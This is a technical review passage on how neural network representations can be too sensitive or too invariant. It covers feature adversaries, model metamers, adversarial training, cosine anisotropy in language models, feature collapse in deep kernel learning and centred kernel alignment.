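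The main tests, though, used only random noise and the one-step gradient attack, which can fail simply because the gradient is uninformative at the starting image. Yadav and colleagues found this problem in one family of approximate kernel machines, which appeared robust to attacks that used exact gradients but lost much of their accuracy to an attack that estimated the gradient from the model's outputs. The networks of Ren and colleagues would need to withstand stronger attacks of that kind before they could be considered robust in the worst case.

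## Different inputs that share a representation

Even a much stronger attack of this kind would test only for excessive sensitivity, because it checks whether the output changes after a small edit that should not matter. Testing for excessive invariance requires pairs of inputs that differ in meaning but have nearly the same representation, and a search limited to changes that preserve meaning never produces them.

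Two inputs can match at different points in a network. Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish inputs that share all the activations of some layer, inputs that share the logits (the scores for each class, before the network converts them to probabilities) and inputs that share only the predicted label. Inputs that match at a late layer may differ at an earlier one. Sharing a label is unremarkable because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, any misclassified image shares its predicted label with images of another class, as when the network classifies a 3 as an 8. A match across a thousand logits or several thousand activations is much more informative.

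### Directions that a layer ignores

The simplest cause of such matches is arithmetic. Suppose a layer takes two numbers and returns one:

h = 3x₁ + 4x₂

The inputs (2, 1), (6, −2) and (−2, 4) all give h = 10. They differ by multiples of (4, −3), which adds 3·4 − 4·3 = 0 to h. Later layers receive only h, so they cannot distinguish the three inputs, however they are trained.

The null space of a matrix A is the set of input changes that A sends to zero. If A maps n inputs to m outputs, its null space has n − rank(A) dimensions. The rank is at most m, so a layer with fewer outputs than inputs has at least n − m independent directions in which changing the input doesn't affect the output. The layer can still respond strongly to changes in other directions. If h = 3x₁ + 4x₂, for example, moving the input a distance of 0.1 along (3, 4) changes h by 0.5, while moving it a distance of 1,000 along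 (4, −3) doesn't change h at all. Any other change is a sum of changes along these two directions. The change (5, 0) is the sum of (3.2, −2.4), which has no effect, and (1.8, 2.4), which raises h by 15.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, call these ineffective changes harmless perturbations and extend the idea to whole networks. Nonlinear layers can make more changes harmless. If a unit sets negative values to zero, its output doesn't change as long as its input stays at or below zero. A unit that passes on only the largest value in a patch is unaffected by changes to the other values as long as they stay smaller. These additional harmless perturbations depend on the input, whereas the null space of a linear layer is the same for every input.

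They tested the effect on a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with CIFAR-10 photographs. At the largest size they tried, random noise changed the network's outputs by a root-mean-square of 5.0 and an adversarial perturbation by 11.3. A perturbation from the first layer's null space changed them by less than 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. In another test, they obscured the pictures with null-space patterns and accuracy did not fall, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered it by 32 percentage points. A "harmless" perturbation is therefore one that barely affects the network's outputs, though it may ruin the picture.

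The argument has limits. In many image networks, the first layer has more outputs than inputs, so it need not lose any information. Chen and colleagues adjusted that layer to vary its output size. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, can also carry forward what the layer's matrix discards, as in the residual stream of a transformer. A classifier also needs to discard some information, such as the lighting in a photo of a cat, so the null space is a problem only if it contains differences that matter.

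### Images built to collide

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that collisions can involve completely different pictures. They took a source image and a guide image and searched for a slightly altered source whose representation matched the guide's:

minimise ‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(guide)‖² while no pixel of I differs from the source by more than δ

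Here φₖ is the representation at layer k. They call the resulting images feature adversaries. Most of their tests used CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet that takes in 154,587 values and has only 4,096 at the layer they mainly attacked, close to the output. Any continuous function from the larger space to the smaller one must map some different inputs to the same point, so exact collisions must exist. They tested whether near-collisions exist close to ordinary photographs.

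With δ set to 10 steps out of 255, the search removed about 88% of the distance between the source's representation and the guide's, although the altered image still looked like the source. In 100 random pairs, the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95 times and never gave it the source's label. The match extended beyond the label, since in 71% of the cases checked, the altered image and the guide also had the same three nearest neighbours among other images' representations.

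A feature adversary shows both errors at once. It looks almost the same as the source image but has a very different representation, which nearly matches that of a guide image showing something else entirely. The linear explanation of adversarial examples does not easily account for this. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source, the search never reduced the distance to the guide's representation by more than about a fifth. The method also failed on some handwritten digits and low-resolution images, where they had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible.

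Jacobsen and colleagues dropped the requirement of a small change. They built an invertible network, which has as many outputs as inputs and can be run backwards from any output vector to the one input that produces it. Its first outputs are the logits z, and the classifier ignores the remaining outputs r. They took z from one image and r from another and ran the network backwards:

x = F⁻¹(z from image A, r from image B)

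The resulting picture looked like B, but all its logits were exactly those of A. This worked for handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. The network was a competitive classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet compared with 28.7% for VGG19, a widely used design. A gradient search produced approximate collisions of the same kind in ResNet-152, which is not invertible.

An invertible network preserves all the information in its input, so r still contains what distinguishes A from B, but the final decision doesn't depend on it. Two images with identical logits can therefore have very different representations just before the logits. The mixed images may also be unlike anything in the training data, since they would follow the natural distribution only if z and r were independent. But lack of data can't be the whole explanation. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a similar network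 to distinguish points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, but they still found planes in which a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

### Metamers

The eye reduces a spectrum of light to the responses of three types of sensor, so physically different mixtures of light, called metamers, can look identical. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) built metamers for trained networks and asked people what they saw or heard.

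They began with random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until its activations at a chosen stage matched those of a natural image. They kept the result only if the match was far closer than the match between random pairs of natural images and the model assigned both images to the same class. People then sorted these generated images, called metamers, into 16 categories. For all ten visual networks, human recognition fell as the matched stage got later and was close to chance at the last stages. The networks recognised the metamers just as well as the originals. Two speech networks gave the same pattern when listeners had to pick the spoken word from 793 options.

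The unrecognisable metamers show that a network ignores something people use to name an object, because otherwise all of its metamers would be recognisable. A search that starts from noise is likely to end at a noisy-looking match, so these results don't establish that most metamers are unrecognisable. Feather and colleagues also tried other kinds of starting noise and other search procedures, and recognition remained poor.

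Much of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network. When other models could recognise a network's metamers, people usually could too. The two-number layer shows why this might be. A second layer that computes x₁ + 2x₂ ignores multiples of (2, −1), and any nonzero change to the input alters the output of at least one of the two layers. An input that has to match the original under several networks can differ from it in fewer ways.

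Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, adjusted a single image using several networks in turn, switching networks every ten steps. Groups of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, produced recognisable metamers even at late stages. Other classifiers gave these late-stage images the intended label about 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most of the team's earlier experiments. Groups of ordinary vision transformers did not produce recognisable late-stage metamers. However, the team tested the images on other networks, whose accuracy varied widely, and ran no new trial with people, so the networks could agree because they share the same flaw.

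Whether the mismatch with people is worst at late stages depends on how one measures it. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) altered photographs along directions taken from a network's features and adjusted the size of the change according to whether participants could tell the altered picture from the original. People were less sensitive to changes based on early-layer features than to changes based on late-layer ones, which Kamao and colleagues interpret as worse alignment in early layers. This result is compatible with Feather and colleagues' findings because participants judged whether two pictures looked the same, a stricter test than naming the object, and the study used a single network trained to resist attacks.

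### What training rewards

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is −log p(y | x), the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that this loss leaves room for excessive invariance. Their argument uses mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the invertible network, with logits z and unused outputs r,

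I(y; x) = I(y; z) + I(y; r | z)

The left side is all the information about the label in the image. Training raises the first term on the right. Once the logits contain all of that information, the second term is zero and training cannot raise the first term further, even if r holds a second, independent clue to the label.

Suppose every training photograph of a boat also shows water, and no other photograph does. A network that detects only water can label all of them correctly and reach an arbitrarily low training loss. Replacing the boat with a swimmer would leave this network's logits unchanged. A network that detected both boats and water could reach the same loss, and which of the two training produces depends on the architecture and the optimiser.

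Jacobsen and colleagues propose a loss that moves information about the label out of the unused outputs, r, and into the logits. A second classifier is trained to predict the label from r, while the main network is trained to make it fail. Their guarantee assumes that training succeeds completely and that r does not become more informative about the label when the inputs change.

But cross-entropy can't be the only cause, because Feather and colleagues found unrecognisable metamers in networks trained without labels. Sabour and colleagues also made feature adversaries for an untrained CaffeNet. With orthogonal random weights, the search removed 88% of the distance at δ = 10, the same as in the trained network, and with ordinary random weights it removed 74%. Some of the problem therefore comes from the network's structure and exists before training.

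### Training against the worst perturbation

A different remedy is to change the inputs that the network learns from. Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that minimise the worst-case loss, with perturbations limited to a fixed size ε:

minimise over θ: the mean over (x, y) of the maximum, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of ℓ_θ(x + δ, y)

Each update in adversarial training uses a few gradient steps to look for a perturbation δ that raises the loss on an input x, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at x + δ. This objective targets excessive sensitivity, and there is no obvious reason for it to reduce the opposite error, in which inputs that differ in meaningful ways share a representation.

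Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that it does. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, using the vector just before the final classifier as the representation. Starting from one photograph, they searched for a change that would match the representation of another:

minimise over δ: ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

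For ordinary networks, this search easily produced an image that still looked like x₁ but had almost the same representation as x₂, whereas for adversarially trained networks the matching image came to look like x₂. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the image could move, they found a close match near the starting image for the ordinary network, but for the robust network they found one only when the limit was much larger than the ε used in training. Local stability alone would explain resistance only up to about ε, so training had changed the representation well beyond the neighbourhoods it directly controlled. With the robust network, the search also recovered recognisable pictures from classes absent from the training data.

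A plausible reason is that training against the worst perturbation penalises reliance on fragile features. Relying on a pattern that an invisible change can reverse increases the loss in the inner maximisation, so the network comes to rely on features that only a visible change can alter. Matching another image's representation then requires adding those features to the picture.

The collisions still exist because 2,048 numbers can't distinguish every photograph. A failed gradient search shows that they are hard to find from a particular starting point. Feather and colleagues found that changes to training or architecture made metamers easier to recognise, but in every model they tested, late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural inputs.

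### Stability over too large a neighbourhood

Adversarial training assumes that changes smaller than ε never alter an image's correct label. Tramèr and colleagues examined what happens when this assumption fails. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a member of another class. Pixel distance is a poor measure of change in meaning, so some changes larger than ε*(x) leave the correct label the same. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), training offers no protection against misclassifying images altered by those larger changes. If ε is larger, training teaches the network to keep the old label on an image that now belongs to another class, so no choice of ε is guaranteed to avoid both errors.

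They tested this on MNIST digits. For each digit, an algorithm looked for the closest training image of a different class, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it within a fixed limit. Forty evaluators then labelled the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label for 37 of 100 images. Of 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand under the same limit, 88% got a new label.

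The table shows how often three models gave the same new label as people, counting only automatically altered images that people labeled differently from the originals. All three models label 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

| Model | Few pixels changed | Every pixel within 0.3 | Every pixel within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
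| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary network did best in every column but still made many mistakes, particularly at the 0.3 limit, where smaller changes had moved the successful images into a new class. The adversarially trained model was not meant to be robust to changes of 0.4 or to large changes in a few pixels, but it was excessively invariant to them too.

The clearest case is a network whose designers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, it would keep the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On all 100 automatically altered images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but keeping the original label is the wrong behavior when an image's true label has changed.

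A network can learn this much stability and remain accurate because MNIST digits are centred and upright, so images halfway between two classes hardly ever occur. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this collection, although it would be of little use for handwriting in general. Such a feature survives large changes to the pixels and has little to do with the shape of the digit. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made these shortcuts harder to use and brought the models closer to human judgements, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network.

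Tramèr and colleagues reconcile this with the result of Engstrom and colleagues by noting that the two concern different layers. Their test concerns the final label under bounded changes, and forcing that label to stay constant does not determine whether the representation before it stays constant. The size of ε also differs. An ε of 0.4 per pixel is enough to redraw a digit, and is more than twelve times the 8/255 often used for colour photographs. The MNIST models became worse on altered digits even when trained with an ε below 0.1, so a small ε is not automatically safe. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. They did not measure how much excessive invariance results from training at 8/255.

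## Distances and kernels computed on learned features

Engstrom and colleagues treated two photographs as matching when the Euclidean distance between their representations was small, and most of the other tests so far also use a distance or cosine similarity. These measures are informative only if closeness in the representation reflects a similarity we care about, which training a network to label images or predict words does not guarantee.

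### A valid kernel on any representation

It is tempting to say that kernels stop working on learned features, but a kernel computed on them is still a kernel. Let φ(x) be the representation of input x at some layer, and let k̄ be any kernel on vectors, such as the inner product or the Gaussian kernel. By definition, k̄ has a feature map Ψ, so

k(x, x′) = k̄(φ(x), φ(x′)) = Ψ(φ(x)) · Ψ(φ(x′))

The result is an inner product of two vectors, one computed from each input, which is all that a kernel requires. The proof needs no assumptions about φ, so it holds for a trained network, an untrained one, and one that maps every input to the same vector. In the last case, the Gaussian kernel equals 1 for every pair, so it is valid but can't distinguish between inputs.

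With learned features, the norm bound on a kernel machine's output still holds, but it depends on the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′). A function that is smooth on the features can therefore still change sharply when the image changes slightly.

Measuring similarity with such a kernel requires further assumptions. Distances between features must track the differences that matter for the purpose, and the directions in feature space must have comparable scales. If the kernel is meant to explain why inputs have certain labels, those labels must not have influenced the features.

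### Coordinates on unequal scales

Cosine similarity can depend heavily on a coordinate in which two vectors don't differ. The vectors u = (10, 1) and v = (10, −1) have a cosine of (100 − 1)/101, or about 0.98. Without the first coordinate, they become 1 and −1, and their cosine is −1.

Euclidean distance avoids this problem because it depends only on differences, so it is 2 in both cases. But a large coordinate can dominate the distance when it varies. The vectors (10, 1) and (−10, 1) are 20 apart even though their second coordinates are equal, so a difference of 2 in the second coordinate hardly affects which pairs are closest.

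In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the representations of randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. It was above 0 in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. The vectors tend to crowd into a narrow cone, which is known as anisotropy.

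Ethayarajh corrects cosine similarities by subtracting the average cosine between random words at the same layer. If that average is 0.99, two occurrences of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than two random words are on average, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that context barely affects the word's representation. Wani and colleagues found a cosine of 0.995 between original and shifted images, but whether that is high depends on the average cosine between random images.

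Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced anisotropy to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) + u₂v₂ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) + …

In the cosine similarity of u = (10, 1) and v = (10, −1), the first coordinate contributes 0.99 and the second contributes −0.01. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, using four transformers with 768 coordinates per layer. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed about 99% of the average cosine. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates contributed 97%. In XLNet's final layer, the dominant coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean of about −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

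A large coordinate that never varied would raise all the cosines but might leave their order almost unchanged. To check whether the dominant coordinates behaved this way, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted them and compared the cosines before and after. With one coordinate deleted from XLNet's last layer, the cosines computed on the other 767 explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after they deleted one coordinate and 23% after three. So in both models, a few coordinates largely determined which tokens looked similar.

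The models' predictions depended less on these dominant coordinates than the cosines did. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the coordinates to zero in GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted word probabilities hardly changed, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. The coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so splitting a sentence in two could change a cosine considerably for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

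A simple repair is to standardise each coordinate, using its mean μ and standard deviation σ over a large sample of text:

z = (x − μ) / σ

After standardisation, cosines agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT. The late layers, which had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, did about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant coordinates there also varied a lot.

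Standardising gives every coordinate equal weight, including any that carry only noise. It also treats coordinates separately, so a dominant direction spread across many of them can remain. These models date from 2018 and 2019, so the figures may not hold for current systems, but comparing cosines with those of unrelated inputs takes little compute in any model.

### Cosines that training leaves undetermined

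In some models, the scales of the coordinates are arbitrary, so there are no correct cosines to recover. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove this for a type of recommender system. Let X be a table of which users chose which items. The model learns matrices A and B such that XABᵀ is close to X. Each row of XA is a user's vector, each row of B is an item's vector, and their inner product predicts the user's interest in the item. Steck and colleagues compare two common training objectives:

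1. minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Objective 1 depends on A and B only through their product. Multiplying one coordinate of every item's vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every user's vector by 10 leaves that product unchanged.

Suppose two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (3, 2). The predictions are 5 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the items' first coordinate by 10 and dividing the user's by 10 gives item vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) and the user vector (0.3, 2). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine is now 0.98. Rescaling the second coordinate in the same way instead gives a cosine of −0.98. All three versions fit the data equally well, so the objective does not determine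 the cosine similarity between the items.

When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five known clusters. The similarities between items varied greatly across three moderate rescalings of the same trained model.

Objective 2 penalises the two sets of vectors separately, which removes this freedom. Its solution is unique apart from rotations, and rotations don't change cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines measure similarity well.

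They expect deep networks to have similar problems but do not prove it. Part of this is easy to check, because the next layer's weights can undo a change of scale in a hidden layer, as in the two-layer linear network discussed earlier. This also works for units that set negative values to zero, if the scaling factors are positive. A penalty on the size of the weights restricts this freedom, much as objective 2 does.

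Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from computing cosines on vectors that the model learned to compare by inner products. If every item's vector must have length 1 during training, the model can no longer rescale coordinates freely, because rescaling one generally changes the vectors' lengths. CLIP, for example, normalises its vectors before it computes the training loss. Normalising only after training is too late, because the vectors' directions already depend on the arbitrary scales.

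The argument holds for most collections of vectors but not all, contrary to Bouhsine's claim. For example, if two items are at (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.8 and the second by √0.2 keeps both lengths at 1 but changes the cosine from 0 to 0.8. Such exceptions require the squared coordinates of every item to satisfy the same linear equation, which is unlikely in a large and varied collection.

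The two sides also disagree less than the title of the reply suggests. Steck and colleagues say that cosine similarity is not the underlying problem, and they list training with cosines among their remedies. Neither paper shows that a well-determined cosine tracks meaning. CLIP's cosines are well determined in Bouhsine's sense, yet Salvatore and colleagues easily made images that look like noise to a person but CLIP matches to a caption about a bedroom.

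### Features shaped by the labels

When a network is trained on labeled photographs, a kernel on its learned features tends to give high similarity to photographs of the same class and low similarity to photographs of different classes, whatever the labels are. This pattern therefore does not show that the labels follow a natural similarity between the pictures.

In the extreme case, the network's only feature is the label, with φ(x) = 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The inner-product kernel is then 1 within each class and −1 between classes, and the function f(x) = φ(x) fits every label with a norm of only 1. By these measures the labels look perfectly smooth, but they would look just as smooth if they were random and the network had memorised them. A meaningful test has to compute the kernel on images and labels that were not used to train the features.

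Deep kernel learning trains the features and the kernel together. It applies a standard kernel k̄ to the output of a network with weights θ:

k(x, x′) = k̄(φ_θ(x), φ_θ(x′))

This kernel is usually used in a Gaussian process, a kernel method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. Training maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over all the functions that the kernel allows. Statisticians often use the marginal likelihood to choose a few settings, such as kernel width, because it penalises needless complexity.

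That protection can fail when the settings include all the weights of a network. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022) reports that optimising so many parameters this way can cause pathological behaviour and severe overfitting.

### Feature collapse

A Gaussian process is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs because its uncertainty grows away from the training data. With one noise-free training input x₁ and a Gaussian kernel, the variance of the prediction at x is

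1 − k(x, x₁)²

A similarity of 0.99 gives a variance of about 0.02, while a similarity of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.99. In deep kernel learning, though, similarity depends on the features the network learns. In feature collapse, a form of excessive invariance, the network gives an unfamiliar x the same representation as x₁. The similarity is then 1 and the variance is 0, so the model assigns no uncertainty to an input unlike its training data.

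van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trace the collapse to the training objective. The logarithm of the marginal likelihood contains a term for how well the model fits the labels and a complexity penalty, which is proportional to

log det(K + s²I)

K is the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, s² is the variance of the label noise, and I is the identity matrix. By the end of training, the fit term is close to a constant, so training can improve the objective only by making the determinant of K + s²I smaller. For two training inputs with similarity k and no noise, the determinant is 1 − k², which falls from 0.99 to 0.02 as k rises from 0.1 to 0.99. The objective therefore improves when the network moves training inputs closer together.

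This explains only why training inputs collapse onto one another. The objective doesn't include unfamiliar inputs, so nothing stops the network from mapping them into the region where it has squeezed the training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network flattened the plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

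### Bounding the stretch from both sides

The proposed remedy is to make the network itself bi-Lipschitz, the condition that Li and colleagues assume for the map from texts to meanings:

c · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ C · ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart in the representation, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes as a guarantee of sensitivity. The upper bound stops a small change to the input from causing a large change in the representation, which the paper describes as a guarantee of smoothness.

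Residual layers make it possible to bound distances both above and below. A residual layer computes h(x) = x + g(x), where the skip connection carries x forward unchanged. Suppose g multiplies distances by at most a, where a < 1. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the skip connection preserves that distance, and adding g changes it by at most a · d. The outputs are therefore between (1 − a)d and (1 + a)d apart.

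Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on g. During training, it estimates the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can lengthen a vector, and shrinks the matrix if that value is above the limit. For a network of l layers, Goldenberg, Schram and colleagues (2023), in *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions*, give the combined bounds, which they credit to earlier work:

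c = (1 − a)^(l−1) and C = (1 + a)^(l−1)

With ten layers and a = 0.9, c is 0.1⁹, or 10⁻⁹, and C is 1.9⁹, or about 320. Two inputs one unit apart may end up anywhere from a billionth of a unit to about 320 units apart. A Gaussian kernel of any ordinary width cannot distinguish points a billionth of a unit apart, so the guarantee does not rule out collapse in practice. With a = 0.1, the range narrows to between 0.39 and 2.4, but each layer can then change distances by at most a tenth, which limits what the network can learn.

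Real networks often don't meet even the conditions for the weak guarantee. In their main experiment, van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit on each matrix to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. At that limit, 1 − a is negative, so the lower bound holds trivially. For most convolutional layers, they also used an estimate of the singular value that can be too low, and they acknowledge that the layers that shrink the image are not bi-Lipschitz.

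A linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs has a null space, so its c must be 0. Goldenberg and colleagues dealt with this in a model of electrical equipment by projecting its inputs onto the 64 directions in which the training data varied most. The projection shortened vectors of length 39 or more by at most about 0.015. But the projection still discards any unfamiliar signal outside those 64 directions, and the method is meant to detect unfamiliar signals.

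### What the constraint achieves in experiments

The evidence for these constraints is therefore mainly experimental. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested whether the models were more uncertain about photographs of house numbers than about CIFAR-10 test images. The table reports AUROC, the probability that a model is more uncertain about a random house number than about a random CIFAR-10 test image, so 0.5 is chance. SV-DKL and GPDNN are earlier versions of deep kernel learning, and DUE is their method, which adds the constraint to GPDNN.

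| Model | Feature network | Constrained | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | VGG-19 | No | 93.6% | 0.498 |
| GPDNN | VGG-19 | No | 93.7% | 0.876 |
| SV-DKL | Wide ResNet | Yes | 95.7% | 0.959 |
| DUE | Wide ResNet | Yes | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Ordinary classifier | Wide ResNet | No | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| Five classifiers combined | Wide ResNet | No | 96.6% | 0.967 |

The rise from 0.498 to 0.959 for SV-DKL doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the constrained version also used a different network. An ordinary Wide ResNet without a Gaussian process already scored 0.932, so much of the improvement may come from the architecture.

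DUE also did well on a medical task, predicting the effect of a treatment from lists of facts about infants. When van Amersfoort and colleagues removed the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty, the error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when they removed cases at random. Removing cases by uncertainty instead of at random lowered the error of a combination of five ordinary networks from 1.14 to 0.76.

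Mukhoti and colleagues found that the Gaussian process may be unnecessary. They trained an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fitted one Gaussian distribution per class to its representations. They treated inputs in low-density regions as unfamiliar. Their method, DDU, scored 0.979 on the same house-number test, compared with 0.977 for five combined networks and 0.944 for a single ordinary network.

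Deep kernels with these constraints are still used. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses residual connections and spectral normalisation to avoid overfitting and feature collapse when predicting thousands of related quantities at once, such as climate measurements.

### Whether input distance is worth preserving

The deeper objection is that a network should not preserve input distance if that distance doesn't track meaning. "The physician arrived late" and "Our doctor didn't get here on time" are seven word edits apart. "The physician never arrived late" is one edit from the original and contradicts it. If the network is bi-Lipschitz with respect to edits, the paraphrase ends up at least 7c from the original and the contradiction at most C. The paraphrase can be the closer of the two only if

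C > 7c

A constraint that keeps C below 7c would force the wrong order on this example, while a looser one would allow the right order but not help produce it. Measuring the distance between inputs by their token vectors instead of by edits does not obviously help, since inserting a word near the start shifts the position of every later word.

Whether the constraint is useful depends on what the representation is for. Detecting unfamiliar inputs may only require that their representations differ from those of familiar inputs, and it might be acceptable for a detector to flag an oddly worded paraphrase. But a search engine should place the paraphrase next to the original. The inequality would suit both purposes if its input distance measured meaning, which neither edit distance nor pixel distance does.

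In work on images, van Amersfoort and colleagues use a network because distances between raw images are not very meaningful, but they also constrain the network to approximately preserve those distances. These aims conflict, because a tighter constraint brings the method closer to a kernel on pixels.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether such methods can detect when a model is wrong. They corrupted CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and other distortions, and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated incorrect predictions from correct ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, DDU scored 0.673, below an ordinary classifier at 0.782. SNGP, another method that combines spectral normalisation with an approximate Gaussian process, scored 0.833, and an ensemble of networks scored 0.850. They did not test DUE because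 they considered it too similar to SNGP to add much.

They then had models label every pixel of simulated street scenes as the light and weather changed. DDU scored 0.467, slightly worse than chance, while SNGP and an ordinary classifier scored 0.853 and 0.854. Mukhoti and colleagues' good results are consistent with this, because detecting unfamiliar images is a different task. A model can correctly label a photograph with unfamiliar blur and mislabel an ordinary one.

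SNGP's results suggest that preserving distance is not what makes these uncertainty estimates poor. Postels and colleagues point out that SNGP derives its uncertainty from its predictions, while DDU uses only an input's position in feature space, which also reflects details irrelevant to whether the label is right. But when they varied the strength of the distance-preserving constraint on rotated handwritten digits, they found no clear link between a stronger constraint and better uncertainty estimates. They suspect the cause is the reliance on Euclidean distance, which they consider meaningless for images, but they did not test that explanation separately.

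Only one method improved clearly with stronger regularisation. It trains the representation to retain enough information to reconstruct the input, which avoids choosing a distance in advance. For text, however, a representation that preserves the exact words must differ between a sentence and its paraphrase, and the reconstruction requirement does not limit the size of that difference.

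## Comparing sets of representations with centred kernel alignment

A distance or a cosine compares two vectors. Given a thousand sentences and a paraphrase of each, we can compute a thousand distances to measure how far each sentence's representation moved. We can also treat the originals and the paraphrases as two sets and check whether they have the same internal arrangement, with the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart. The two results can disagree completely, because a whole set can move while its internal arrangement stays the same.

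Scores for the arrangement of representations are mainly used to compare different networks. Separately trained networks have no coordinates in common, so subtracting one network's vector from another's is meaningless, but the similarities among the same inputs can be computed within each network and then compared. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed the most widely used score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). For networks with the same design but different random starting weights, CKA reliably matched each layer with its counterpart, which several older measures failed to do. CKA can also compare one network's representations of clean and perturbed inputs.

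### How linear CKA works

Linear CKA takes four steps:

1. Write the representations of n inputs as the rows of a table X, and the second set of representations as the rows of a table Y, with the inputs in the same order. The two sets can have different numbers of features.
2. Centre the data by subtracting from each column its mean.
3. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of inputs i and j in the first set, and Lᵢⱼ is their inner product in the second. Tables of this kind are called Gram matrices.
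4. Multiply matching entries of K and L, add up the products, and normalise:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) explains that the numerator is the inner product of the two tables after each is unrolled into one long vector. CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables of similarities. Apart from a constant factor, the numerator also estimates the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence.

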